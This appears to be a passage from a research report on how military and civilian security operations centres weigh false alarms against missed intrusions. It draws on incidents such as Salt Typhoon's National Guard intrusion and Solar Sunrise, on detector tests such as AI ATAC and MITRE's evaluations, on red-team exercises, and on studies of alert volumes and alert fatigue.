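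Better detectors would have solved only part of the problem. According to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Navy*, the Navy assumed that its contractor, Hewlett-Packard, was securing certain databases, but the contract did not require this, and the Navy had assigned nobody to oversee their security. Adjusting a detector's confidence threshold does not help if nobody is monitoring the system. Where the Navy did have sensors, Tighe wanted more variety, including tools that look for suspicious behaviour as well as known signatures.

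### The Army National Guard, 2024

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group known for breaking into American telecommunications companies, had access to one state's Army National Guard network from March to December 2024. The public learned of the intrusion from a Department of Homeland Security memo dated 11 June 2025, which the transparency group Property of the People obtained. The memo summarised Pentagon findings and did not name the state.

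Defense One (2025) quotes the DHS memo's main finding, that Salt Typhoon collected the configuration of a state's Army National Guard network and its traffic with Guard networks in every other state and at least four territories. The traffic included administrators' credentials and network diagrams for those other networks. SecureWorld's *Salt Typhoon Breached U.S. Army National Guard, DHS Memo Reveals* (2025) reported that the intruders also took service members' personal information. The missed intrusion therefore made many other networks easier to enter, and their detectors would have had little to flag if the group logged in with a real administrator's password.

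The damage depends heavily on how soon defenders find out. Administrators can change stolen passwords within days of learning of the theft, but a stolen network diagram may stay useful for years because the layout changes slowly. National Guard units also help protect civilian infrastructure, and SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks* (2025) reports the memo's warning that the compromise could hinder that work in a conflict with China.

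The dates and the list of stolen material come from an official memo, so they are fairly reliable. The memo may understate the extent of the attack, since MeriTalk reported that federal agencies spoke of attacks on several Guard networks. SecureWorld describes the nine months of access as undetected, but the published accounts do not explain how the intrusion was discovered. Perhaps no detector raised an alert, or somebody dismissed one. Both count as missed intrusions, but they call for different remedies.

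### Teenagers mistaken for Iraq, 1998

On the first Monday of February 1998, analysts at the US Air Force's monitoring centre in San Antonio saw warnings of intrusions into about half a dozen networks. The analysts were used to hundreds of suspicious entries a day, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. These intrusions stood out because they all exploited the same weakness in the Solaris operating system and appeared to come first from Harvard, then from institutions in Utah and Texas. In December, the Pentagon had told administrators to fix the weakness, but many had not.

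The Air Force notified the FBI the next day. *Items Proposed for Dissemination* (1998), an FBI memo to the attorney general, reported that attempts to use this weakness against military and government systems had risen sharply from mid-January. It may therefore have taken two or three weeks to recognise the campaign.

The United States was then sending some 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq. Investigators traced part of the intruders' route to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of very few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), he recalled that after about a week officials thought the intruders were "probably hackers",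 but the foreign connection left them unsure. On 18 February, the FBI told its field offices that the Pentagon still had major concerns about the scale and timing of the intrusions (*Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion*, 1998).

A week later, federal agents searched the homes of two 16-year-olds in California, who both confessed. A teenager in Israel had been guiding them. Investigators had taken about three weeks from the first report to identify the culprits.

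The alerts in this case, which investigators called Solar Sunrise, were correct, but the inference that Iraq was responsible was wrong and rested on weak evidence. Hackers commonly relay their traffic through other people's computers to hide its origin, and these hackers had also used machines in Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. An Iraqi intelligence service would have had good reason to avoid the gateway that pointed most directly to Iraq. The timing also proved little, because people tried to break into the Pentagon's computers every day, and some attempts were bound to coincide with a crisis.

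The suspicion did not lead to retaliation. The response required round-the-clock shifts, a crisis team and nine court orders to trace the intruders. Staff also lost confidence in their own networks. US Pacific Command told its users to review even traffic from military and government addresses, and not to assume any connection was trustworthy. Hamre explained that once someone has tampered with data, staff must compare it with old backup tapes before they can rely on it again.

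The intrusion was serious because the teenagers had entered unclassified systems for logistics, administration and accounting, which the CIA's director described as central to deploying forces. If officials had dismissed the alerts as the work of bored students, they would have underestimated the danger, even though their guess about the culprits was correct.

In an earlier case, another government might have blamed the United States for a hacker's theft. In 1994 Air Force investigators watched a hacker copy data from a Korean atomic research institute, using computers he had taken over at Rome Laboratory, a military research site in New York. *At War With Sweepers, Sniffers, Trapdoors, and Worms* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997) describes their alarm at not knowing whether the institute was in North or South Korea. If it was in the North, its staff would have found their data going to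 a US Air Force computer and might have taken the theft for an act of war. The institute turned out to be South Korean, and the hacker was a teenager in London. The investigators had let him carry on so that they could trace him, which exposed South Korea to theft through American computers. The laboratory's 33 subnetworks were also offline for several days, according to the National Security Archive.

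### When defensive action causes the outage

In July 2015 intruders got into the unclassified email system of the US Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer. Officials suspected Russia and said that the intruders had not reached classified material. Defenders took the system offline, and about 4,000 military and civilian staff went without it for roughly two weeks. At ten working days each, they lost email for a total of about 40,000 working days, although they still had telephones and classified systems.

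The shutdown was a response to a true alert, but defenders who believed a false one could also have shut the system down. That outage would probably have been shorter, because investigators could have restored service once they found no intruder. But confirming that a network is clean takes time, so a false alarm might still keep a system of this kind offline for days.

A false alarm in civilian antivirus software caused widespread harm on 21 April 2010, when the security company McAfee sent its customers an update with a faulty signature. The signature matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, so McAfee's software treated the file as a virus and removed or isolated it. Computers running one version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and some hospitals postponed operations. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair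 many computers by hand.

US military computers were exposed to the same kind of mistake because, after the 2008 worm, the Defense Department had sped up the introduction of its Host-Based Security System, which ran on McAfee's products. The remedy for a missed intrusion can thus create a new way for a false alarm to do damage. However, armed forces often test updates before distributing them, and this exposure does not establish that any military computer installed the faulty update.

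The McAfee error also shows a limit of the staffing calculations in the previous section, which treated false alarms as separate events that each take five minutes. A bad signature for a common file produces the same false alarm on every computer at once, including those technicians would use for repairs. Even a detector with a very low false positive rate over a year can therefore disable a headquarters.

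Security software with deep access to a computer can disrupt operations without raising an alert. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and interrupting hospital services. The failure illustrates how far a single error can spread when many organisations give the same product this kind of access. It is not evidence about false alarms, because the software had not mistaken anything for an attack.

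### How military costs differ from civilian ones

Armed forces that miss an intrusion may see no loss until a war begins, whereas a company usually loses money, customers' data or working time and learns of much of the loss within months. The diagrams and credentials stolen from the National Guard had done no visible damage when the memo became public. The harm from their theft depends on how likely a conflict is and what the attacker could do with them once it started, and nobody can estimate either well. A commander may give that harm too little weight when comparing it with the certain inconvenience of disconnecting a network.

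Disconnecting computers by mistake can put lives at risk in civilian organisations too, as the hospital closures after faulty updates show, but armed forces are more likely to have an opponent waiting to exploit the outage. An enemy who knows that a certain signal makes a headquarters disconnect itself could send that signal just before an attack.

A government that blames the wrong intruder may attack a country that did nothing, a risk of escalation that companies hardly face. In 2008 the US military's offensive cyber unit proposed ways to disable Agent.btz on computers outside the military's networks, including some in other countries. Senior officials refused because the worm appeared to be for spying and did not justify such an aggressive response. They were probably wise, given the later doubts about who made it. In the later debate over rules, the State Department worried that the military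 might accidentally disrupt a server in a friendly country. The standing rules signed in 2011 confined the military to defending its own networks unless the president gave special permission.

These rules reduce the risk that a false alarm leads directly to retaliation. They do less to reduce the slower-moving danger seen in 1998, when a correct alert and a plausible explanation reached the president before the evidence could support them. A detector can show that someone has entered a network, but it seldom provides much evidence of who sent them or why.

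Repeated false alarms may also make commanders distrust their sensors, but the incidents here offer only indirect evidence of this. None of them documents a commander who ignored a true alert because earlier ones had been false. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Marine Cyber Fought Off All Net Attackers Since 2013*, Tighe told reporters that much of what people call attacks on the department is untargeted criminal malware, which adds to the background noise in which more capable intruders can hide. The thumb-drive ban suggests how quickly security staff can lose the goodwill of units whose work they interrupt.

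### When a false alarm is the worse mistake

On an office network in peacetime, a missed intrusion usually does more harm than a false alarm. Losing email for a week is a nuisance that ends when service returns, but credentials and diagrams stolen over nine months can cause trouble long afterwards. An unnecessary shutdown does more harm when people depend on the system from minute to minute. Tighe warned that isolating part of a network or shutting down servers to fight an intrusion could "shut down the Navy", because every other commander's mission depends on the network.

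The table compares false alarms and missed intrusions in four situations. Its judgements are inferences from the incidents above, since none of them involved a detector on a weapon system in combat.

| Situation | Cost of missing the intruder | Cost of disconnecting by mistake | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters office network in peacetime | Months of stolen plans and passwords | Days without email | Missed intrusion |
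| Supply network during a deployment | The enemy learns of shipments or alters them | Units wait for fuel and ammunition | Depends on the intruder's aim |
| Weapon system in combat, intruder only copying technical data | The enemy learns how the system works | The crew cannot defend itself | False alarm |
| Weapon system in combat, intruder about to disable it | The crew loses the system for as long as the intruder can manage | The crew loses the system until it restarts | Depends on how long each outage lasts |

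The last situation is the hardest. Suppose restarting a ship's air-defence radar takes two minutes and removes any intruder, while an intruder left alone would disable the radar for an hour. If every minute matters equally, restarting wastes two minutes after a false alarm and saves 58 after a true one. By the expected-cost rule, the crew should restart the radar if the chance of an intruder exceeds about 3 per cent.

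If a missile is on its way, restarting the radar could deprive the crew of its only chance to respond. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers 36 kilometres in two minutes, which may be more than the distance at which the radar first detects a missile flying close to the sea. The crew would do better to leave the radar running even if an intruder were probably present, because the radar might still detect the missile, which it cannot do while restarting.

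An intruder who only collects information can still do harm in combat. If the stolen information includes a ship's position, the enemy may use it to aim the next missile, and disconnecting the leaking system could be urgent. The urgency depends on how soon the enemy can use the information, so a commander needs to know what data the system holds as well as what it does.

Defenders also have options short of disconnecting everything. During Solar Sunrise, investigators kept the teenagers out of new sites and steered them towards computers they had already entered. The teenagers downloaded worthless files there while investigators continued the trace. A response like this does little harm if the alert is false, but it requires skilled staff and time, which a ship under attack may not have.

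### What secrecy and selection hide

Published incidents are a poor sample of both missed intrusions and false alarms. Undiscovered intrusions cannot appear in the record, and the most skilful intruders are the most likely to be missing from it. Most false alarms also go unpublished, because an analyst closes the alert after a few minutes, or a unit loses its connection for an hour and logs the outage as a technical fault. The public record therefore makes missed intrusions look more common, relative to false alarms, than they are.

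Many cases become public only because someone leaks them or an official has a purpose in describing them. Property of the People obtained the National Guard memo, and newspapers reported the Navy intrusion before the Navy discussed it openly. The Pentagon officially described the 2008 worm two years later, in an article in which Lynn argued for a new approach to cyber defence. Tighe told senators about Rolling Tide while warning them against budget cuts. Both accounts may be accurate, but both officials had reason to stress the danger of missed intrusions, and no comparable office has an interest in publicising false alarms.

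Official totals do not show how many intruders got in. Senators were alarmed in 2014 that attacks on the US military's transport command had risen from 45,000 to nearly 100,000 in a year. General Paul Selva, the nominee to lead the command, said the figure counted probes and attempts, not successful intrusions. In 2015 Tighe said that the Navy had defeated every attack since Rolling Tide, but she meant that no enemy had completed an operation, and she accepted that intruders might have gained initial entry.

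More detailed assessments exist in secret. *A Review of U.S. Navy Cyber Defense Capabilities* (National Research Council, 2015) is the abbreviated public version of a classified report. To compare false alarms with missed intrusions properly, a researcher would need a military network's complete log of disconnections, with the reason for each and what investigators later found. Armed forces have good reason to keep such a log secret, since an enemy could use it to learn which false signals cause the most disruption.

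## Tests of detectors and of defended military networks

The incidents in the previous section became public because somebody noticed an intruder. Testers carry out the attacks themselves, so they can also count the attacks that nobody noticed. Some tests measure a product in a laboratory, while others measure the people and equipment that defend a working network.

### Simulated traffic in 1998 and 1999

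DARPA ran the 1998 test that supplied figures for the earlier calculations, and ran another in 1999. For both, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated weeks of artificial network traffic, inserted attacks, and compared each detector's alerts with a list of the inserted attacks.

John McHugh, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a critique of both tests in 2000. One of his main objections was that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that set off false alarms. A low false positive rate in either test was therefore weak evidence that a detector would raise few false alarms on a real network. Recall depended less on the background traffic but did depend on which attacks the laboratory chose.

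### Eight malware detectors and 100,000 files

The US Navy later commissioned a test of commercial products on real files. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran it as the first of three prize challenges, the third of which tested response tools with human operators. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes the test but does not give its date. The products are now more than three years old.

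Six of the eight tools were endpoint detectors, which run on the computer they protect. Vendors entered four of these, all based on machine learning, and the researchers added two signature-based products as baselines. The other two tools were a network detector, which opens files in a virtual machine and watches what they do, and a machine-learning algorithm from a security company. The challenge rules kept all the products anonymous, so a buyer cannot use the results to choose between them.

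Half of the 100,000 files were malicious. The harmless ones came from popular download sites and most of the malware came from a public collection, but about 1,000 of the malicious files were new programs that the detectors should not have seen before. For each trial, software started a fresh Windows virtual machine with one detector installed. It delivered a file, waited about 90 seconds to give the detector a chance to recognise the file before it could do anything, then opened the file and waited about 90 seconds more. Running the 800,000 trials one at a time would have taken about four and a half years, so the researchers ran about 2,000 at once and finished testing each tool in about 15 hours.

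| Tool | Method | Recall, all malware | Recall, new malware | False alarms on 50,000 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | Machine learning | 44.8% | 45.5% | 195 |
| Tool 2 | Machine learning | 46.8% | 40.1% | 47 |
| Tool 3 | Machine learning | 50.6% | 38.1% | 33 |
| Tool 4 | Machine learning | 45.8% | 27.8% | 18 |
| Baseline 1 | Signatures | 48.7% | 3.8% | 5 |
| Baseline 2 | Signatures | 64.9% | 4.4% | 11 |
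| Network detector | Machine learning | 79.1% | 59.4% | – |
| Algorithm | Machine learning | 60.0% | 59.7% | – |

The last column follows from the average cost the researchers assigned to each harmless file. Their published precision figures for Tool 4 and the two baselines do not match those costs, and they gave no costs for the last two tools.

Most of the endpoint tools found only about half the malware. Signatures almost never caught new malware, while the machine-learning tools caught between 28 and 60 per cent of it. A defender running all eight tools would still have missed about 23 per cent of the new malware, compared with 2 per cent of the malware already in public collections.

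Tool 1 found a smaller share of new malicious programs than of known ones, of which it found 81 per cent. The new files were all programs, and Tool 1's recall on them was similar to its overall recall. But its overall recall was much lower than 81 per cent because it missed every malicious PDF, web page, image and text file in the test. Baseline 1 also missed every malicious PDF, whereas Baseline 2 caught 92 per cent of them. For a headquarters that receives mostly documents, the results for each file type would matter more than the overall figures.

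Commercial testers had reported far better results. In 2022 the testing company AV-Test gave an industry average of 99.8 per cent recall on new malware, and another, SE Labs, found about ten products that were more than 99 per cent accurate in most tests. Bridges and colleagues think the commercial tests were too easy to reveal differences between products. They also cut the tools off from the internet in their own tests, which may explain part of the gap because some products send difficult files to the vendor's servers for analysis. Tools on a ship at sea or on SIPRNet may normally run without that connection, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for many military users.

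The researchers did not check that every malicious file ran properly or that every label was correct. Some apparent misses may therefore have been files that did nothing.

### From a balanced test to a year of alerts

Tool 1's precision was 99.1 per cent in a test where half the files were malicious, a far higher share than real computers receive. The researchers used a SOC's logs for about 30 computers to estimate that a detector examines 50,000 files in its first year. They took the share of malware, 1.16 per cent, from earlier research. That gives 580 malicious files and 49,420 harmless ones.

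Tool 1 would catch 44.8 per cent of the 580, or about 260. In the test it raised a false alarm on 0.39 per cent of harmless files, which would mean about 193 false alarms in a year, so 57 per cent of its alerts would be true. Baseline 1 would raise about 282 true alerts and 5 false alarms, so 98 per cent of its alerts would be true. The two tools' precision differed by less than one percentage point on the balanced files, yet Tool 1 would raise nearly 40 times as many false alarms.

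Even 1.16 per cent may be too high an estimate of the share of malicious files on a well-run military computer, since it means more than one a day. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, Tool 1 would raise about 22 true alerts and 195 false alarms a year, so only about a tenth of its alerts would be true.

### What the errors cost

To rank the tools, the researchers estimated what each would cost on one computer in its first year. A false alarm costs $35.05, nearly all of it for half an hour of an analyst's time. A malicious file that the tool never catches costs $1,000. If the tool catches the file before it runs, the damage is close to zero and there is no added staff cost, because the researchers assumed that the software quarantines the file. If the tool catches the file later, the added costs are triage, two hours of incident response ($140), and damage that grows fastest about a minute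 after the file opens.

On these assumptions, Tool 1's detection costs are $331,516 and Baseline 1's are $356,854. Tool 1 saves about $31,900 on malware but raises 188 more false alarms, so Baseline 1 is cheaper if a false alarm costs more than about $170. At the model's rate of $70 an hour, that pays for less than two and a half hours of work. A false alarm that cut a staff officer off from the network for a morning could easily cost more.

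Tool 1's cost advantage is also less solid because Baseline 1 catches 22 more malicious files a year. Baseline 1 costs more mainly because it examines a file only when somebody opens it, and the model then includes the cost of staff time. Tool 1 usually quarantines the file first, and the model includes no cost for this. But the model does include half an hour of an analyst's time for each harmless file that a tool flags, and nobody can know beforehand which flagged files are harmless. Including the same half hour for each malicious file that Tool 1 quarantines would remove about a third of its advantage.

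The dollar totals are implausible and deserve less attention than the comparison between tools. At Tool 1's rate, a network of 10,000 computers would lose $3.3 billion a year. Bridges and colleagues concede that the figures seem high and describe the model as a worst case. It assumes that every computer is the first to encounter each piece of malware, whereas modern products can block a file across the network once one computer has detected it.

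The model also assigns the same maximum cost to all malware, which hides the main advantage of machine learning, its ability to detect new malware. A hostile state can write new malware for a particular target. In the researchers' example, about six malicious files a year are new, and the machine-learning tools outperform both baselines once the maximum cost of a new file reaches about $35,500. That isn't much for a military network, given that the Navy spent about $10 million on repairs after the 2013 intrusion.

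A military buyer may therefore face serious harm both from false alarms, which favours Baseline 1, and from missed new malware, which favours the machine-learning tools. One way to deal with both is to quarantine files automatically when they match a signature and send the other tools' alerts to an analyst, provided there are few enough to read.

### Newer tests of commercial products

MITRE's product evaluations imitate a known group's attack step by step, so they can test more than file recognition. In the 2024 round, some vendors had more false positives than detections.

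The next round, which MITRE (2025) published in December, imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, one test consisted entirely of harmless activity, and products from three of the 11 vendors, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked some of it. These errors matter more than false alerts to an analyst would, because the software had already acted.

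During the simulated attacks, the products of CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET each raised a handful of alerts, while those of Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester attributes the difference largely to software that groups related alerts into one case, and does not think the products with fewer alerts necessarily detected less. A product that raises few alerts can still give false alarms, as Cybereason's did when it blocked harmless activity.

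The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026). Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they needed the resources elsewhere. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that the organisation might have made the test too hard. The remaining vendors may differ from those that left, and their advertising is a poor guide to the results. In SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), the Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warns that vendors who claim 100 per cent may have shown only their best results or used settings unrealistic in normal service.

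In September 2026 the testing company AV-Comparatives announced that 11 of 14 products had passed its latest test (AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026)). A SOC can't work out from a pass mark how many alerts it would have to judge. SE Labs is running a more informative test, in which its staff imitate state-backed groups and other attackers. They record whether each product stops the attack early or only detects the intruder while the attack continues. Poireault reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are among the participants, and that SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

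These newer tests show that current products still mistake harmless activity for attacks. But they are not enough to update the Navy's error rates, because a single test of harmless activity provides far less evidence than thousands of harmless files.

### Red teams on military networks

A detector's alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. A red team tests the whole defence by attacking a network with permission and seeing whether the defenders notice. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sponsors such attacks during military exercises and reports on them to Congress.

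In exercises and tests in fiscal 2014, DOT&E found that attackers with only beginner or intermediate skills could put many military missions at risk. During the exercise Turbo Challenge 14, however, defenders at US Transportation Command stopped the red team from disrupting the command's missions. DOT&E credited skilled local defenders and security-conscious users and administrators. It called this one of the few times a major command had quickly detected and thwarted an attacker of intermediate skill.

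By fiscal 2018, some red teams were finding it harder to break into military networks, according to a MeriTalk account based on DOT&E data from 50 tests with commands and services and nearly 70 other events. But DOT&E judged that opponents were improving at least as fast. These assessments don't include the number of attacks that defenders noticed or missed, so they don't give a recall figure for the formulas in the earlier section.

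The tests probably overstate how well defenders perform. DOT&E acknowledged that its red teams were less capable than the most advanced real attackers. Exercises are also short, while a state's intruders can wait for months. DOT&E therefore expanded the use of teams that stay on a command's network for long periods, which it considered far better at imitating a hostile state.

Commanders also limit what a red team may do. An exercise costs millions of dollars and has other training goals, so they seldom let participants experience realistic disruption. DOT&E warned that this leaves troops and leaders with "a false sense of confidence" and makes them slow to detect real attacks. In its fiscal 2020 assessment, it reported that commands which regularly trained under cyberattack were better able to sustain their missions. The training may be the cause, but better-prepared commands may also be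 more willing to accept such attacks. Each assessment costs $400,000 to $800,000, compared with $8 million to $18 million for a large exercise, so a commander can find the expense worthwhile without being certain of the benefit.

### The Joint Regional Security Stacks

The Defense Department planned to replace the separate defences at individual bases with Joint Regional Security Stacks, which are sets of firewalls, intrusion detectors and other equipment at regional sites. In its fiscal 2019 assessment, DOT&E criticised the department for installing the Stacks on its unclassified network to meet a schedule, although multiple assessments had indicated that they did not help to defend against realistic threats.

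DOT&E also found that the department had put the Stacks into service before adequately training their operators, and that the Stacks did not significantly help those operators. The published findings do not show how much better the same equipment would have performed with adequately trained operators.

In February 2020, DOT&E and the Defense Information Systems Agency assessed the SIPRNet version of the Stacks and two other systems on that network. Edwards (2021) reported in *DOD Testing & Evaluation Assesses Cyber Posture of Joint Regional Security Stack* that the results were poor. A poorly secured Stack is particularly dangerous because an intruder who controls it may be able to see or alter the traffic of every base behind it.

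Recent results are harder to obtain. For fiscal 2025, DOT&E had too little data to judge how well US Cyber Command's main set of shared systems would support its missions under cyberattack. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes similar gaps for a Navy system that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Unplanned maintenance prevented its cyber test on the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, and the result for Zumwalt-class destroyers is classified. These assessments concern whether a system survives an attack, which is broader than whether anyone detects the attack.

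### Similar attacks on two civilian networks

Two civilian tests show in more detail how defenders miss a red team. The US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked a government services organisation and a water utility at the same time with similar methods. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises the results.

At the government organisation, the red team sent phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. It then took control of the whole network and read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed, but nobody had. The red team's actions set off alerts, but thousands of false alarms from ordinary business hid them, many with higher severity ratings. The organisation also had several SOCs that could not see one another's information.

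In one case, an analyst did look at a true alert about a server that manages other computers. The defenders could not find out who owned the server, so they dismissed the alert as a false positive. An up-to-date list of servers and their owners might have kept them from missing the intrusion, but a more accurate detector would not have.

The water utility's SOC detected each phishing payload as it ran and isolated the affected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes. To continue the test, staff who knew about it ran the red team's software on a chosen computer. From there the red team gained control of this network too, so the rapid detection of phishing did not prove that the network's internal defences were strong.

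CISA attributed the different outcomes to people and processes. That is plausible, but a comparison of two organisations cannot show how much false alarms, divided SOCs and analysts' limited authority to act each contributed. The lesson about divided SOCs may also apply to the US military, whose network has 45 areas of operation.

### What these results can predict

Failures in a test predict real performance better than successes do. Baseline 1 missed every malicious PDF in the Navy's test, and the same version would probably miss similar files on a warship. Similarly, a command that misses a moderately skilled red team will probably miss a hostile intelligence service, but a command that catches the red team may still miss the intelligence service.

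The false positive rate in the Navy's test is a poor guide to the rate on a military network. The harmless files in the test came from popular download sites, so the vendors had probably already seen many of them. Armed forces also run specialised programs that few others use, and a classifier trained on common software may wrongly flag them. An objection similar to McHugh's about artificial traffic therefore applies to this test, even though all the files were real.

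The Navy's test also provides little evidence of how well detectors catch intruders who use stolen passwords instead of malware. MITRE's scenarios cover more of this behaviour, but some of it is hard to score. In the 2025 round, MITRE dropped a test in which the attacker altered the trust between login systems, because the malicious actions were hard to distinguish from an administrator's legitimate work (Forrester). Leaving out the attacks that most resemble normal work tends to make detectors look better than they are.

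A military user could get more relevant figures by testing on its own network. Outside exercises, DOT&E already runs events in which staged activity helps defenders adjust their sensors. If testers planted a known set of attacks during a normal fortnight, they could measure recall from those attacks and count the false alarms that the unit's own traffic set off. They would have to investigate the remaining alerts before calling them false, since a real intruder might also be on the network. They would also need to repeat the test after the unit deployed.

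## What records, interviews and surveys show about alert fatigue

At the government organisation that CISA's red team attacked, true alerts went unnoticed among thousands of false ones. Researchers and vendors often attribute such failures to alert fatigue, a decline in attention, accuracy or willingness to respond that comes from too many alerts of little value. This explanation combines three claims: SOCs receive too many alerts, most of those alerts are false, and analysts therefore miss attacks. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others, because true alerts could overwhelm a team, and a team could work through mostly false alerts without missing an attack.

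### Alerts and the people available to read them

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois provides computing power to researchers and runs some government and military applications. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring software raised on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. The software raised an average of about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020, though a wave of scanning from hijacked devices in 2018 inflated that figure. From December 2020, after the centre had tuned its rules, the average was about 25,000.

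In the later period, an automatic system dealt with 45 per cent of the alerts, for example by blocking the address responsible. That left about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. At five minutes each, the rate in Erbacher's staffing estimate, these alerts would take about 1,150 hours a day, while nine people working eight hours each have 72. The team cannot have given most of them individual attention.

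A count of alerts overstates the number of decisions, so these figures do not mean that the team neglected its work. One intrusion in November 2021 raised 1,101 alerts in under four hours. Nearly all were of the same type and concerned the same server, so an analyst who understood one understood the rest. Millions of other alerts were notices about logging failures, which nobody would triage as possible attacks. But even after two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers identify harmless causes, about 5,900 alerts a day had no known explanation, which is about seven times as many as nine people could examine one by one.

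The centre's network is unusually open because researchers connect to it from all over the world. A closed network should attract fewer alerts. But the records cover only one monitoring tool, and the team also received alerts from other tools.

Analysts elsewhere give mixed accounts of their workload. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. Twelve of the 20 respondents agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. Nine received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large organisations received more than 100,000. The researchers found participants through senior staff they already knew, so these proportions are a poor guide to SOCs in general.

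Some teams keep their workload within limits. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage detection rules at nine organisations, two of them in government. One team could process about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number it received. Its junior analysts passed about five of those to more senior colleagues. The researchers found that teams match their rules to the staff they have, and that an extra set of rules could upset that balance. A manageable queue may therefore result as much from the rules a team has switched off as from a quiet network.

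Detectors produce more alerts than people could read one at a time. On some teams, but not all, analysts receive more than they can handle.

### What makes an alert false

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | A server that an intruder had taken over |
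| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% | Outsiders scanning for vulnerable computers |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% | Authorised security tests, logging failures |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% | – |

A failed attempt is still an attack, so the alerts about it are true, but few of them needed an analyst. The researchers identified these attempts from the automatic system's records, so software had already blocked them. Between 49 and 73 per cent of alerts were false if failed attempts count as attacks, depending on what caused the unknown ones, and about 99.99 per cent were false if only successful attacks count. The records therefore support the claim that most alerts are of no use to an analyst more strongly than they support the claim that most are false.

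The share of alerts from successful attacks also depends heavily on one intrusion. All but 13 of the 1,114 came from the intrusion of November 2021, in which the intruder used the captured server to make 1,069 attempts to log in to other computers. An intruder who set off almost no alerts could have done as much damage, and the share would have been about 85 times smaller.

Benign triggers are false alarms, even though the rule worked as intended. About three-quarters of those in Illinois came from two sources. Outside firms hired to test the centre's security set off 2.7 million, mostly while looking for a single software flaw in early 2022, and logging failures accounted for almost 2.6 million.

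A SOC can set its software to ignore alerts from a tester's address, but it does not always know the address. Some of the internal computers that appeared to be scanning the network were legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly informing the SOC. The most persistent apparent attacker in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had installed to test the blocking system and had not documented.

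Several people whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed described similar problems. A manager at a British security company said that rules correctly identified vulnerable versions of Java, but that many customers kept using those versions. Another rule flagged "drop table", a database command that an attacker can use to delete data. One customer apparently sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale raised an alert. The manager could not turn off the rule because the customer might suffer a real attack of that kind.

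Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most supposed false positives are benign triggers. Their interview evidence comes largely from the manager and from an incident responder in Bulgaria, which is thin support for a general claim. The Illinois records make the claim more credible. Of the 10.5 million alerts that nobody linked to an attack, 67 per cent were benign triggers, and the researchers counted only those with clear evidence.

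The distinction may also explain a disagreement in the research. In a 2019 study, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC staff and found that they did not consider false positives a serious problem. But in the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 respondents said their tools frequently produced them. An analyst who regards a benign trigger as a correct alert may be tired of useless alerts and still tell a researcher that false positives are uncommon.

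A small number of rules can produce most of a SOC's alerts. *Ruling the Unruly*, by Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology (2025), examined two customers of a commercial SOC, a large educational institution and an IT company. Over 390 days, the detectors raised about 30 million alerts, and the SOC reported 42 incidents in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded. The SOC had about 290,000 rules. It treated some 9,000 as sources of background information, and only 791 of the others raised any alerts. About 80 per cent of those averaged less than one alert a day.

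The noisiest rules often matched activity only loosely connected with an attack. One raised an alert whenever anyone requested the administrator's page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites, even if the server did not have ColdFusion. Another raised an alert on "Go-http-client", a standard label that some malware attaches to its web requests. Many legitimate programs do too, and one such program could set off an alert with every request it made.

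### Where familiar figures come from

The claim that 99 per cent of alerts are false comes from one person, a lead analyst at a medium-sized British company that monitors other organisations' networks. The analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This was an estimate made in conversation, and the researchers did not check it against the company's records. They put the figure in their title and wrote that the alarms behind it were mostly benign triggers, although the analyst's published remarks do not include that explanation.

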